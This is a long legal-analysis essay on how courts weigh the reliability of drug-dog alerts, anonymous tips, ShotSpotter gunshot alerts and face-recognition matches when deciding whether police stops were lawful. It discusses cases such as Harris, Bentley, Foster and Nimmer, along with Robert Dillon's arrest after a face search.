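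Controlled tests do not always predict how dogs perform elsewhere. *Explosive detection canines in the field* reports trials in which 56 dog teams in three regions each took a standard certification test and searched realistic scenes. Teams in one region did significantly better on the certification test, while results in the other two did not differ significantly. The highest regional false alert rates were 13 per cent on the certification test and 15 per cent in the realistic scenes. Kagan's preference for controlled tests therefore looks sensible as a starting point, provided the tests resemble the searches dogs do in the field.

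### The dog at the bottom of the class

In October 2010, police in Bloomington, Illinois, stopped Larry Bentley for drifting out of his lane. A dog named Lex alerted to his car, and officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine. Bentley's lawyers presented Lex's field record in court. In *United States of America v. Larry Bentley* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit noted that Lex alerted 93 per cent of the time officers had him sniff a vehicle, and that they found drugs after 59.5 per cent of his alerts.

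The head of the institute that trained Lex testified that he did not like to see such a high alert rate. He thought the rate was high because Bloomington officers called in dogs only when they already suspected drugs. Lex's handler may also have contributed by giving him a rubber hose stuffed with a sock every time he alerted in the field, whether or not there were drugs. Chief Judge Wood called this practice "a terrible way to promote accurate detection".

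She still upheld the search. The trial judge had acted properly under *Harris* in hearing both sides' experts and preferring the government's. She also thought 59.5 per cent was good enough on its own, since her court had accepted a dog with a 62 per cent record and other federal appeals courts had accepted 57 and 43 per cent. She warned that this should not become a "race to the bottom".

Lex's success rate is weak evidence of his ability to detect drugs. Of every 100 cars he sniffed, he alerted on 93, and officers found drugs in about 55 of those, so at least 55 of the 100 cars contained drugs before he sniffed any of them. Even if the seven other cars were all clean, his alert raised the chance of finding drugs only from about 55 per cent to just under 60. In that case, he also alerted on about 38 of the 45 cars in which there was nothing to find, a false alarm rate of 84 per cent. Some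 of those cars may have held residue or well-hidden drugs, but the officers' choice of cars still accounts for nearly all of his success rate.

The result in Bentley's case may still be right. Before Lex arrived, Bentley had changed his story about where his girlfriend lived, and officers had noticed a spare tyre on the back seat. They also found far more cash on him than he had admitted carrying. The government conceded that it lacked probable cause without the dog, though Wood suggested it had conceded too quickly. But a court that asks only how often a detector's alerts prove right can credit the detector with the officers' judgment. Courts should also ask how much the alert added to what the police already knew.

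### When the handler expects an alert

Wheetley said he hid the drugs for Aldo's weekly exercises himself. If so, he knew where they were, and Aldo could have picked up the locations from his posture or gaze. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reports a test of how much a handler's beliefs matter. According to UC Davis Health (2011), the researchers took 18 certified police dog teams to a church that was new to both dogs and handlers. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the location of one.

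None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had only the red paper, one had only decoys (hidden sausage and tennis balls to interest the dogs), and one had the paper at the same place as the decoys. Each team searched each room twice, making 144 searches in total. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but the paper changed where they occurred. In the marked rooms, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper drew more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls did. Searches that correctly ended without an alert were more common in the unmarked rooms.

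The experiment cannot show whether the handlers cued their dogs or reported alerts that the dogs never gave, because an observer wrote down what the handlers called out and nobody analysed the dogs' behaviour on video. The researchers had also lied to the handlers about where the scents were, which goes further than the ordinary uncertainty of a traffic stop. Lit, a former handler, called for a repeat with cameras. The researchers said the findings did not mean that such teams could not do their jobs.

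DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filmed the dogs as 20 professional teams and 39 amateur sport teams searched three areas, of which only the first two contained a target. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and told the others nothing. The false alert rate did not differ between the groups. In a second experiment, whether the judge who knew the answer watched or faced the wall made no significant difference to accuracy.

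These results are only slightly reassuring about cues. Handlers who knew that one area was empty were just as likely as the others to say afterwards that they had expected a scent in the third area, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. Each professional group also had only ten teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The teams were not especially accurate either. Among the professionals, 40 per cent gave a false alert in the empty area, and 50 and 35 per cent missed the targets in the other two.

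A handler can also affect the result by deciding what counts as an alert. *Far-Fetched Uses of Drug Detection Dog Alerts* criticizes *United States v. Braddy* (2021), in which the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court found probable cause although the dogs had never given their trained final signal and the officers had instead recognized other behaviour as meaningful. Tish (2024), in *Such Good Boys*, calls such vague signs "casting" alerts and contrasts *Braddy* with a 1998 Fifth Circuit decision. In *Insights from the field*, handlers explained that a dog's responses can be subtle and that another handler may not get the same work out of it, whereas a firearm works the same way for anyone.

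Software is more like the firearm here. The station camera does not respond to the officer's expression, and its alert threshold stays where someone set it. But people can still be involved later in the process. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) describes ShotSpotter, a gunshot-sensor system in which both an algorithm and human examiners assess a sound before the company alerts the police. The examiners' expectations could affect the result, much as a handler's could.

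### Callers who do not leave a name

Judges trust an anonymous tip less and usually want the police to check it first. On 22 April 1987, a caller told police in Montgomery, Alabama, that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a particular time, get into a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken right taillight and drive to Dobey's Motel. The caller said she would have about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car and saw White come out empty-handed. They followed her for four miles as she took the most direct route to the motel, and had her stopped just short of it. She agreed to a search, and they found marijuana in an attaché case and later three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

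The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop in *Alabama v. White* (1990), though it called the case close. The tip alone would not have been enough, because it gave no reason to think the caller was honest or well informed. But the caller had correctly predicted White's movements. Anyone could have described a parked car, but few people would have known where she was about to go, and someone who knew that might well know about the cocaine too.

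Justice Stevens, dissenting, replied that neighbours often know when a person leaves for work and where she is going, but not what is in her briefcase. For all the record showed, White might have worked the evening shift at the motel. The caller could have been someone with a grudge, or even another police officer with a hunch.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a bare anonymous tip did not justify a stop and frisk. The caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young Black men there, including J.L., who was wearing a plaid shirt. They saw no gun or unusual behavior, but they frisked him and found a gun in his pocket. Florida argued that the tip was reliable because its description matched J.L. Justice Ginsburg answered that an accurate description only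 helps police identify the person the caller means to accuse, and that a tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". She also refused to make an exception for tips about guns.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more trusting in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014). A woman had called 911 to report that a silver Ford pickup had run her off Highway 1, and she gave its plate number. An officer found the truck about 18 minutes later and followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving. He stopped it anyway, and police found 30 pounds of marijuana. Five justices upheld the stop on the basis of suspected drunk driving. Justice Thomas reasoned that the caller claimed to have seen the event herself and had reported it soon afterwards. He also relied on the fact that 911 calls can be recorded and traced, so a caller who lies risks prosecution.

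Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a caller's claim to have seen something herself does nothing to show that it happened. He guessed that drunk drivers commit about 0.1 per cent of careless or reckless traffic violations, and said the majority needed some basis for thinking the figure was at least 5 per cent. He thought five minutes of faultless driving had made drunkenness even less likely.

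Under the reasoning of *J.L.* and *Whiteley*, the officer at the railway station gains little by confirming that she has found the man in the picture. A prosecutor would prefer to rely on *Navarette*, because the camera records the scene directly, its alert arrives at once, and police know exactly where the alert came from. But Justice Thomas, who wrote that opinion, valued these features mainly because they discourage lying, which is not a concern with a camera. They don't show that the system can distinguish a pistol from an umbrella. At least one court has refused to apply the tip cases to gunshot sensors at all.

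### Dog, caller and sensor

| | Drug dog | Anonymous caller | Sensor or camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can answer questions in court | The handler and trainer | Nobody, unless police trace the caller | An engineer, or a human reviewer if there was one |
| Who could deceive the police or the court | The handler | The caller | The vendor or operator |
| What people can test beforehand | Responses to hidden samples and empty places | Nothing | Hits and false alarms on recordings or staged events |
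| Who controls the test data | Police, trainers and certifiers | Nobody, as there is none | Often the vendor |

A gunshot sensor ought to be easier to check than an anonymous caller, whom nobody can test in advance, or a drug dog, which may respond differently from one day to the next. Engineers can play the sensor the same ten thousand recordings twice, and can add fireworks or slamming doors without telling the operator. A license plate reader's errors are even easier to count, because a person can compare each photograph with the number the reader produced.

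In practice, the defence may learn more about a drug dog than about ShotSpotter. Wheetley had to answer questions about Aldo's lapsed certificate, and Bentley got Lex's field record and an awkward admission from his trainer. The MacArthur Justice Center's *Commonwealth v Ford Amicus Brief* (2021), which urges judges to reject ShotSpotter alerts as grounds for a stop, argued that nobody had published data on how often the system responds to sounds other than gunfire, and that its methods were secret. According to Truthout's *Police Tech Isn't Designed to Be Accurate*, an article hostile to the technology, the company once accepted a contempt charge rather than obey a court order to show how it had assessed sounds in a Chicago case.

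*Harris* could either ease or worsen the problem of this secrecy. A vendor would need proof from a controlled setting to benefit from the presumption, and a defendant could attack that proof. But Kagan did not say what makes a certifying organization genuine. A private company had certified Aldo, and in *Bentley* the judges accepted the standards of the institute that had trained Lex, partly because it had modelled them on those of national associations. A camera vendor might similarly certify its own product after testing it on its own pictures.

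Kagan's reasoning points to a stricter reading. She trusted tests in which the tester knows the correct answer, and she wanted recent training for dogs without a certificate. By the same reasoning, an outside tester would have to try the camera's current version on crowds with umbrellas, phones and insulin pumps, in lighting like the station's. The camera would need a new test after a major software update, since a defendant could fairly argue that the police had tested a different system.

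### Who checks, and when

In *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Maneka Sinha (2024) analysed numerous state and federal opinions involving technologies said to predict or detect crime or to identify who committed it. She concluded that the law has failed to require any real scrutiny of their reliability. She attributes this partly to judges' routine deference to an officer's judgment about suspicion. When the officer has in effect handed that judgment to a device, judges end up deferring to the device, which has none of the experience that was supposed to justify deference.

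Sinha would make reliability part of the Fourth Amendment question, and she offers courts a framework for assessing it whenever police rely on such technology to justify a search or seizure. *Harris* poses a difficulty because it struck down a reliability requirement, but Kagan objected to a fixed list on which one missing item decided the matter against the state. She still expected the state to produce some proof that the dog was reliable, and a judge can require the same for a camera without dictating the form of proof. *R.W.* need not prevent this either, because a judge who gives an alert little weight when nobody has shown that it means anything has still considered it along with everything else.

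Wheetley did not have to prove Aldo's record at the roadside. He acted on the alert, and a judge examined the dog's training later. The same approach would work for cameras if the police force tested the system before using it and kept the results for court. This would answer the objection police may raise that the officer at the station has only a few seconds, perhaps with an armed man in front of her, and cannot read a validation study first.

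The testing must come before the stop. Kagan wrote that courts "do not evaluate probable cause in hindsight" when she rejected Harris's argument that the fruitless searches proved Aldo wrong. The same principle should bind the prosecution. If, on the day it stopped the man in the grey coat, a force had no evidence that its camera worked, a good test result six months later would not show that it had reasonable grounds for the stop. It is less clear whether the officer herself must know the results, but *Hensley* suggests that it may be enough for her department to have them.

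Judges at later hearings also don't hear about most of the mistakes. A judge learned of the second search of Harris's truck, in which Wheetley found nothing, only because the first had led to charges. Sinha therefore recommends separate policy measures for searches and seizures that never lead to a prosecution. For instance, a city could require its police to log every alert and what officers found, even when they let the person go.

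## Linking a person to a detected event: gunshot sensors

The camera at the railway station picked out a particular man, whether or not he had a gun, but a gunshot sensor detects only a noise. Its alert gives police reason to think that somebody recently fired a gun near a certain address, but doesn't identify the shooter. An officer who stops a person there needs other evidence connecting that person with the shot. American courts have decided several cases about ShotSpotter, the gunshot-sensor system described earlier, and the judges have argued mostly about how strong that connection must be.

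### From a bang to a message

SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, puts microphones on light poles and other structures. In Pittsburgh they cover about a third of the city, according to the local news outlet Public Source. Each microphone records loud noises and when they arrive. Sound travels roughly 1,100 feet a second, so if a bang reaches one microphone a tenth of a second before another, the source was about 110 feet closer to the first. The system combines several of these time differences to calculate where the noise came from. A reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether it is gunfire or something similar, such as a firework or a backfiring car. If the reviewer decides it is gunfire, the police receive the time, the number of shots and an approximate location.

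A Pittsburgh officer told a court that a gunshot alert takes 30 to 45 seconds and is accurate to within 80 to 100 feet. In the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Commonwealth v. Jeiffry Rosario* (2025), a Boston officer put the delay at about a minute and described a "guaranteed" radius of 85 feet. A circle with a radius of 100 feet covers nearly three-quarters of an acre, which in a city can include many homes and part of the next block.

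Staff can also refine a location later. The Boston Bar Association's *When Technology Testifies* describes a murder case in Springfield, Massachusetts, in which police used an automatic report to show that someone had fired five shots 200 to 300 yards from the victim's body. An employee then mapped the same shots to an exact address at the police's request. An officer on the way to a shooting has only the automatic estimate.

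A gunshot alert does not describe a person. In *State of Wisconsin v. Avan Rondell Nimmer* (2022), Justice Rebecca Dallet noted that police do not learn from an alert how many people fired, what they look like, whether they stayed or fled, whether they left by car or on foot, or even whether they were outdoors.

### Five shots on Hoffman Street

At about 2 a.m. on 17 September 2019, Officer Nathan Powers of the Pittsburgh police received an alert for a single shot near 1439 Hoffman Street. While he was driving there, a second alert reported four more shots at the same address. He estimated that he arrived 10 to 15 seconds later. A car stood facing the wrong way with its headlights on, with Jamar Foster in the driver's seat and Tiffany Towns beside him. Powers saw nobody else on the street.

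Powers turned on his emergency lights. Foster got out and walked towards a house, while Towns stayed in the car and moved around as if trying to grab things, "like, her purse". Powers ordered Foster to come back, but he kept walking until officers drew their guns. They handcuffed him on the ground. He had no weapon or drugs on him, but he smelled of alcohol and had a suspended licence. A judge refused to suppress the evidence and convicted him of drunk driving and driving while suspended.

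The sensors had correctly detected gunfire. According to the criminal complaint, police found three spent cartridge casings beside the car and a pistol in Towns's bag. Towns said she had fired it by accident, and she later pleaded guilty to carrying it without a licence. So the police had apparently detained Foster over shots his companion had fired. Neither the casings nor her account could help justify the stop, because Powers learned of them afterwards.

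Dougherty (2026), writing for five of the seven justices of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, upheld the stop in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*. He first determined when the seizure occurred. Under Pennsylvania's constitution, an order to stop is a seizure even if the person ignores it, so Foster's refusal to come back could not count against him. The Fourth Amendment protects less here, because under it a verbal order is a seizure only if the person obeys.

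Dougherty then considered what Powers knew when he gave the order. Nobody disputed that the two alerts indicated five gunshots. Gunfire on a residential street at 2 a.m. suggested a crime, since Pittsburgh bans shooting in public places with few exceptions. Foster and Towns were the only people at the location, and Powers had come so quickly that the shooter had little time to hide or flee. Dougherty also thought Foster and Towns had both reacted evasively to the police car. He cited *R.W.*, decided the month before, for the point that a passenger's behaviour can cast suspicion on the driver. He wrote that these facts were enough together, though perhaps none would have been enough alone.

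Dougherty refused to count the neighbourhood's reputation. When the prosecutor asked whether this was a high-crime area, Powers said that the district "has its hot spots" and that this section had been one "in the past". Dougherty held that the prosecution must prove that an area was high in crime at the time of the stop, and that such vague testimony did not prove this. Justice Mundy (2026) joined his opinion but disagreed on this point. She wrote that Powers had worked in the district and knew it personally, and that Foster's own lawyers had called it a high-crime area in their briefs.

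ShotSpotter alert counts would be unreliable evidence for a police force trying to meet Dougherty's demand for proof, because false alarms would inflate them and a district without microphones would have no alerts, however much shooting went on there. As Dallet noted, Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that some officers were already treating the number of alerts in an area as a reason to make more stops and pat-downs.

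Dougherty also declined to treat an alert as an anonymous tip. Foster had argued that such a tip cannot justify a stop without other support, and that the same rule should apply to a sensor alert. The prosecution replied that a microphone, unlike a caller, cannot lie out of malice. Dougherty thought the comparison needlessly complicated a simple question about the circumstances as a whole. He therefore did not have to decide how far police must check an alert before relying on it.

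### An empty field and a concert

Justice Donohue (2026) dissented, objecting that the court had taken the case to decide how much weight nearness to an alert deserves and had then avoided the question by adding other facts. She thought those facts added nothing. Powers never called Towns's movements furtive or said that they made him suspect Foster, and a woman about to leave a car may well reach for her purse. On cross-examination, Powers agreed that Foster was already walking away when the emergency lights came on. Dougherty read the testimony as conflicting and resolved the conflict for the prosecution, as appeal courts do for the side that won the original hearing.

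That left only Foster's nearness to the shots. Donohue assumed the gunfire was real and asked what connected him with it. She reasoned that the connection weakens with time and distance and also depends on the place. Someone alone in a field just after a gunshot there very probably fired it, but being just as close to a gunshot at a crowded concert would prove almost nothing about any one person.

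She then worked out how near Foster had been. ShotSpotter took 30 to 45 seconds to send the second alert and Powers took another 10 to 15 to arrive, so at least 40 to 60 seconds had passed since the last shots. Someone jogging at 10 feet a second could have been 400 to 600 feet away. Another car could have pulled up in that time. The headlights, the driver walking to a house and the passenger gathering her things were all consistent with a couple who had just arrived.

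The location was uncertain too. The alert could be out by more than 30 yards, and nobody had established whether to measure from the front of the property, its centre or the back. Powers was asked whether the shots might have come from the next block, and he said the lawyer would have to ask a technician. He had not testified that the neighbouring blocks were empty. On this evidence, Donohue would have held that Foster's nearness to the alert did not justify the stop. She did not say that nearness could never be enough, since it is the only evidence against the person in the field.

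Dougherty answered that a minute or less is very fast and that courts cannot demand scientific certainty. But Donohue's question was how many people could have fired the shots, including those Powers could not see. Hoffman Street looked like the empty field, but it was lined with houses. An officer would also expect to find the street empty if the shooter had run indoors. At his trial, Foster said he had been in his mother's house, heard the shots and come back out to the car where Towns was waiting.

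Suppose, for illustration, that a shooter has a 40 per cent chance of still being in view a minute after firing. If an officer sees two people and nothing distinguishes them, each has a 20 per cent chance of being the shooter. Little more than a third of the federal judges in the 1982 survey would have accepted that probability as enough for a stop. With 20 people in view, each person's chance would be 2 per cent. Evasive behaviour can raise the probability for one of them, which is why the justices disagreed so sharply about the purse and the short walk.

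Justice Wecht (2026) agreed with Donohue except that he would never let a neighbourhood's crime rate count towards suspicion of a person. He compared ShotSpotter with an officer's knowledge of where crime happens. He wrote that police may use either to decide where to go, but that neither can replace individualized suspicion.

### What officers had besides the alert

Other courts had upheld stops near ShotSpotter alerts before *Foster*, and each relied on evidence beyond the alert. In Peoria, Illinois, the system reported two shots on a short dead-end street at 4:40 a.m. on 29 July 2018, and three more soon afterwards. A dispatcher told Officer Travis Ellefritz that several cars were leaving and that a man was running north. Ellefritz turned into the street, saw one car coming towards him and blocked it a little over five minutes after the first alert. The people inside pointed behind them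 and shouted, "They are down there!" Terrill Rickmon, the passenger, had a bullet wound in his leg and a handgun under his seat.

In *United States v. Rickmon*, Flaum (2020) upheld the stop for a divided panel of the Seventh Circuit. He compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would justify a stop. But here emergency calls had confirmed the shooting, the crime was dangerous, and this was the only car on the only road out at an hour with hardly any traffic. Ellefritz also knew the block from earlier calls about gunfire. The judges refused to count an emergency call that nobody had broadcast to him.

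Chief Judge Wood, who had upheld the search based on Lex's alert in *Bentley*, dissented. In her view, only its presence on the street set this car apart. Ellefritz had admitted he would have stopped any car there. The broadcast also seems to weaken the majority's inference. If several cars had already left and a man had run off, the shooter could have been in any of those cars or on foot. Wood noted that nobody had suggested Rickmon fired a shot, and his wound made him look like a victim.

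Officers in Washington had more information. They reached a residential block late on 6 April 2019, a minute and a half after hearing of an alert there, and found Chauncey Jones walking away quickly. They saw nobody else outside. While they looked for victims, a dispatcher reported that neighbours were calling about gunshots. An officer then called out to Jones for about ten seconds before he stopped and took off his headphones. Police found a pistol in his waistband.

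*United States of America v. Chauncey Allan Jones* (Pillard, 2021) held unanimously that these facts justified the stop. Jones conceded that someone had recently fired a gun on the block, so he disputed only his connection to the gunfire. His headphones explained why he had not answered the officer, but she could not see them under his hood when she called to him. Because this was a federal case and Jones was not seized until he stopped, those ten seconds counted against him.

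Pillard contrasted *Jones* with an earlier case, *United States v. Delaney*, in which her court had found a stop unlawful. On New Year's Eve, officers had heard seven or eight shots from several directions and drove around for about a minute. They questioned a man in a parked car because he had kissed his companion as they approached, which they thought odd. A sensor has an advantage over the human ear here. In *Jones*, it identified a single block, which gave the officers a small area to check for other people.

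At 10:06 on a Saturday night in June 2019, two officers in Milwaukee reached the scene of a reported shooting within a minute of the alert. Avan Nimmer was the only person they saw. He doubled his pace when he noticed the police car, dug around at his left side and turned that side away from an approaching officer. He had a handgun in his waistband. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the stop, but they rejected the trial judge's remark that police should investigate anyone they met within a couple of blocks in the first minute or two.

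The justices in *Nimmer* disagreed about how much the alert contributed to reasonable suspicion. Three, led by Justice Rebecca Grassl Bradley, compared it to an officer hearing the shots himself and suggested that police need less suspicion when the crime is serious. Dallet and two colleagues warned against using ShotSpotter as a dragnet and thought the officers' own observations mattered most. They saw nothing odd in a man walking alone on a residential street on a summer evening, and the man turned out to have been near his home. The seventh justice, Brian Hagedorn, declined to decide whether a serious crime lowers the standard.

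Singh (2022), in *Commonwealth vs. Lincoln Ford*, came closest of all these rulings to upholding a stop based only on alerts and a person's presence at the scene. A police officer in Chelsea, Massachusetts, received four alerts within about three minutes, at around 2:20 a.m. Each alert after the first came from further along Bellingham Street. As the officer drove towards the third address, he heard what sounded like gunshots. The last alert was at number 92, and Lincoln Ford was standing in the doorway of the building attached to it. Ford stumbled down the steps towards the officer, apparently drunk, and did nothing evasive. Singh called the alerts "an acoustic trail of breadcrumbs" leading to Ford.

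Four alerts in a line suggest which way the shooter was moving, which a single alert cannot do. They are weaker evidence of gunfire than of direction, because a man setting off fireworks as he walked down the street would leave the same trail. The officer might well mistake the fireworks for gunshots too.

None of these courts upheld a stop based only on a single alert. News From The States reported that the Pennsylvania justices had found the alerts in *Foster* insufficient by themselves, but Dougherty wrote only that no one fact "may" be enough, which leaves open whether alerts alone could justify a stop.

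In *Commonwealth v. Jose Pena Marin* (2025), a Massachusetts Appeals Court case, officers in Holyoke responded to a gunshot alert and found 15 to 20 people outside a nightclub at the address. A parked car pulled away quickly after its driver made eye contact with an officer. A sergeant followed it, patted down a passenger who got out, and found a gun. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to suppress the gun because the police had no particular reason to think that the shooter was in that car. The decision is not binding, and it concerned the pat-down rather than the stop, but the judges reasoned much as Donohue did about the concert.

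The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, has taken up a case with fewer facts. *Commonwealth v. Juan A. Arias* concerns whether police may stop a lone person they see hurrying away from the location of a single alert.

### Misses and false alarms

All of these arguments about the link depend on someone having fired a gun. According to Dallet's concurrence in *Nimmer*, Chicago's inspector general reported that officers responding to alerts found no evidence of a gun-related crime in more than 90 per cent of cases. Many of those alerts may still have been right, because a revolver keeps its casings and a shooter can pick casings up. A lack of emergency calls proves little either, since people who often hear gunfire may stop reporting it, as Bradley pointed out. The share of alerts that police confirmed is therefore only a rough minimum for the hit rate.

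The company disputes the similar finding by New York City's comptroller. After the ruling in *Foster*, a spokesman told TribLive that the company provides technology "operating within established constitutional frameworks", which does not address accuracy. The company did not respond to TribLive's interview requests.

Comparing such figures requires separating false alarms from misses, which are gunshots that don't produce a police alert. Suppose that in one year a city has 1,000 shootings within range of its microphones and 20,000 fireworks, backfires and similar bangs. If the police receive alerts for 950 of the shootings and 1,000 of the other noises, the system misses 5 per cent of the gunfire and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of everything else. As with the station camera, these small error rates would still leave more than half of the 1,950 alerts wrong.

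Tests in which police fire guns at known locations can measure undetected shots and location errors, but they can't measure false alarms unless the testers also set off fireworks and slam doors. Complaints from police are not a much better measure of false alarms, because officers who find nothing usually cannot tell whether anyone fired. A vendor that counted every alert as correct until someone proved otherwise would therefore report very high accuracy. The same problem affects the Milwaukee officer's testimony in *Nimmer* that, after responding to more than a thousand alerts, he considered the system "pretty accurate".

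Reducing missed shootings tends to increase false alerts, and vice versa. If reviewers send an alert whenever they are in doubt, they will miss fewer shootings but report more fireworks as gunfire. A police chief may reasonably prefer that, because a missed shooting can leave a wounded person without help. But missed shootings don't lead to stops, so the number of false alerts matters more to someone police might stop.

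The earlier invented calculation assumed that a gunshot had definitely occurred and gave each of two people a 20 per cent chance of being the shooter. If only half of all alerts are right, each person's chance falls to 10 per cent, and if only one in ten is right, it falls to 2 per cent.

### How courts avoid the question of reliability

Judges have rarely had to put any number on the first step of that calculation. In each of these cases the court upheld the stop without deciding how reliable ShotSpotter is:

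| Case | What the court added to the alert | Why it did not rule on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| *Rickmon* | Emergency calls, only car on the street, early hour, officer's experience | Rickmon did not press the point, and calls confirmed the shooting |
| *Jones* | Neighbours' calls, nobody else outside, quick pace, no response to the officer | Jones conceded that there had been gunfire |
| *Nimmer* | Arrival within a minute, nobody else in sight, hand digging at his side | Nimmer conceded that the system was reliable |
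| *Ford* | Four alerts in a line, shots the officer thought he heard, nobody else in sight | Ford had not asked for a hearing on the science |
| *Foster* | Fast arrival, only two people, movements in and away from the car | Nobody disputed that the alerts indicated gunfire |

Under the totality rule, a judge need not say how much each fact contributes, so she can uphold a stop without deciding how much weight the alert deserved.

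This works well only when the other facts support the part of the case that is in doubt. The emergency calls in *Rickmon* and *Jones* made it more likely that someone had fired a gun, but Foster's walk to the house did not. The walk looked suspicious only because Powers already believed there had been a shooting. If the sensors had picked up a firework, Foster would have been just a man going indoors at 2 a.m. Such facts can strengthen the link between a person and a gunshot, but they cannot make up for weak evidence that there was a gunshot. Nimmer's case falls somewhere in between, because a man digging at his waistband may have a gun whether or not anyone has fired one.

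The trial judge in *Ford* did address the question, and found the system unreliable both in recognizing shots and in locating them. He gave the alerts little weight and suppressed the gun. Singh reversed him, partly by reducing what the alerts had to prove. She wrote that the prosecution was relying on them only as signs of noises that could be gunshots, and that Ford had not challenged that use. She also declined the MacArthur Justice Center's request to rule alerts irrelevant. But if an alert shows only that a noise might have been a gunshot, a judge should give it less weight than a report of actual gunfire, and Singh did not say how much less.

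Critics think judges have been too trusting. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) complained that three justices in *Nimmer* had accepted the manufacturer's claims uncritically. The law review article *Bang!* argues that police use alerts to create suspicion where none exists, and that courts often defer to them when a hunch turns out to be correct. Sinha likewise observes that judges end up deferring to the device. However, the judges in *Jones*, *Nimmer* and *Foster* can hardly be faulted for not examining evidence that the defence never offered.

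Defence lawyers may have had practical reasons for not challenging the science. A challenge takes experts and the company's data, and Jones's lawyer could argue at less expense that nothing tied his client to the shots. The Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses may not help a defendant much at trial either. In an earlier case, *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a ShotSpotter report was not testimony. As Public Source explained, the justices regarded the report as a repackaging of data that the system had generated when the shots were fired, so using it did not violate the defendant's rights.

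## Identifying a person: face matching and plate readers

Face-matching software and licence-plate readers give police a name or a vehicle but no reason to suspect anyone, whereas a gunshot sensor detects an event without identifying a suspect. The reason for suspicion has to come from an earlier crime or from a record, such as a warrant, a stolen-car report or a casino's list of banned customers. In *Glover*, the deputy had the right plate and an accurate record of the owner's revoked licence, so the only doubt was about who was driving. In other cases, police can attach an accurate record to the wrong person or rely on an outdated record about the right person.

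### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil liberties group, represents Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how such a search works:

1. An operator uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. It is often a still from a surveillance camera.
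2. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts its features into a numerical code called a template.
3. It compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, often mugshots and driving-licence pictures, and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
4. It returns the most similar faces as a candidate list, which can contain dozens or even hundreds of them.

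At most one person on the list is the culprit, and if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

Suppose a database holds ten million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares the user's face with a single template. But searching the database takes ten million comparisons, so it produces ten wrong candidates on average, even if the culprit is not in it. If he is in it and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, and without further evidence each has about a 9 per cent chance of being him.

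Real databases can be larger. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs a system called FACES that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 police agencies could use it. At the same error rate, a search of that many images would return 38 or 39 false matches, though some might show the same person. The true rate depends heavily on the probe image, with errors more likely if the image is shadowed or low in resolution, or if the face is turned to one side. An operator can shorten the list by requiring a higher score, but a bad picture of the culprit may then score too low to appear.

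Police sometimes describe a result as a "93 per cent match". Like the station camera's score of 0.93, this figure measures how similar two templates are, not the probability that they come from the same person. Some systems use a scale up to 1,000 instead. The score for a pair of pictures doesn't depend on the size of the database, but a match is less likely to be right when the database is larger. If the culprit is among 10,000 faces and the software finds him, the same error rate will add a wrong candidate in only one search in a hundred, so a candidate is about 99 per cent likely to be him. Among ten million faces, a candidate with the same score has the 9 per cent chance calculated above.

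Even a correct match may not identify the offender. If a detective picks the wrong customer from shop footage for the probe image, the software may correctly name someone who did not commit the crime.

### Robert Dillon and the photographed screen

Dillon's case is still in court, and most of what follows comes from his own allegations. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer photographed the computer screen and that police later used the pictures for the face search, although they could have obtained the video file. The man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the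 camera.

Officer Scott O'Connell took over the investigation. The restaurant's manager told him that the suspect was a regular customer, though she had been busy that night and had not heard everything the suspect said to the girl. O'Connell sent the pictures to other police forces. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run the pictures through a face-recognition program. O'Connell wrote in his notes that they "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The lawyers allege that Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

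Dillon caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell telephoned him that afternoon, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man. In January, another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was completely sure the man was number two, who was Dillon. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. Two days later, an analyst checked the county's plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles and found no sign of either on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

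The case then sat untouched for six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice. He did not mention the phone call, the scar, the plate search, the 300 miles or the manager's statement that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. On 26 August, a deputy from Dillon's county arrested him at home in front of his wife, telling him "it's all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his bond. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October.

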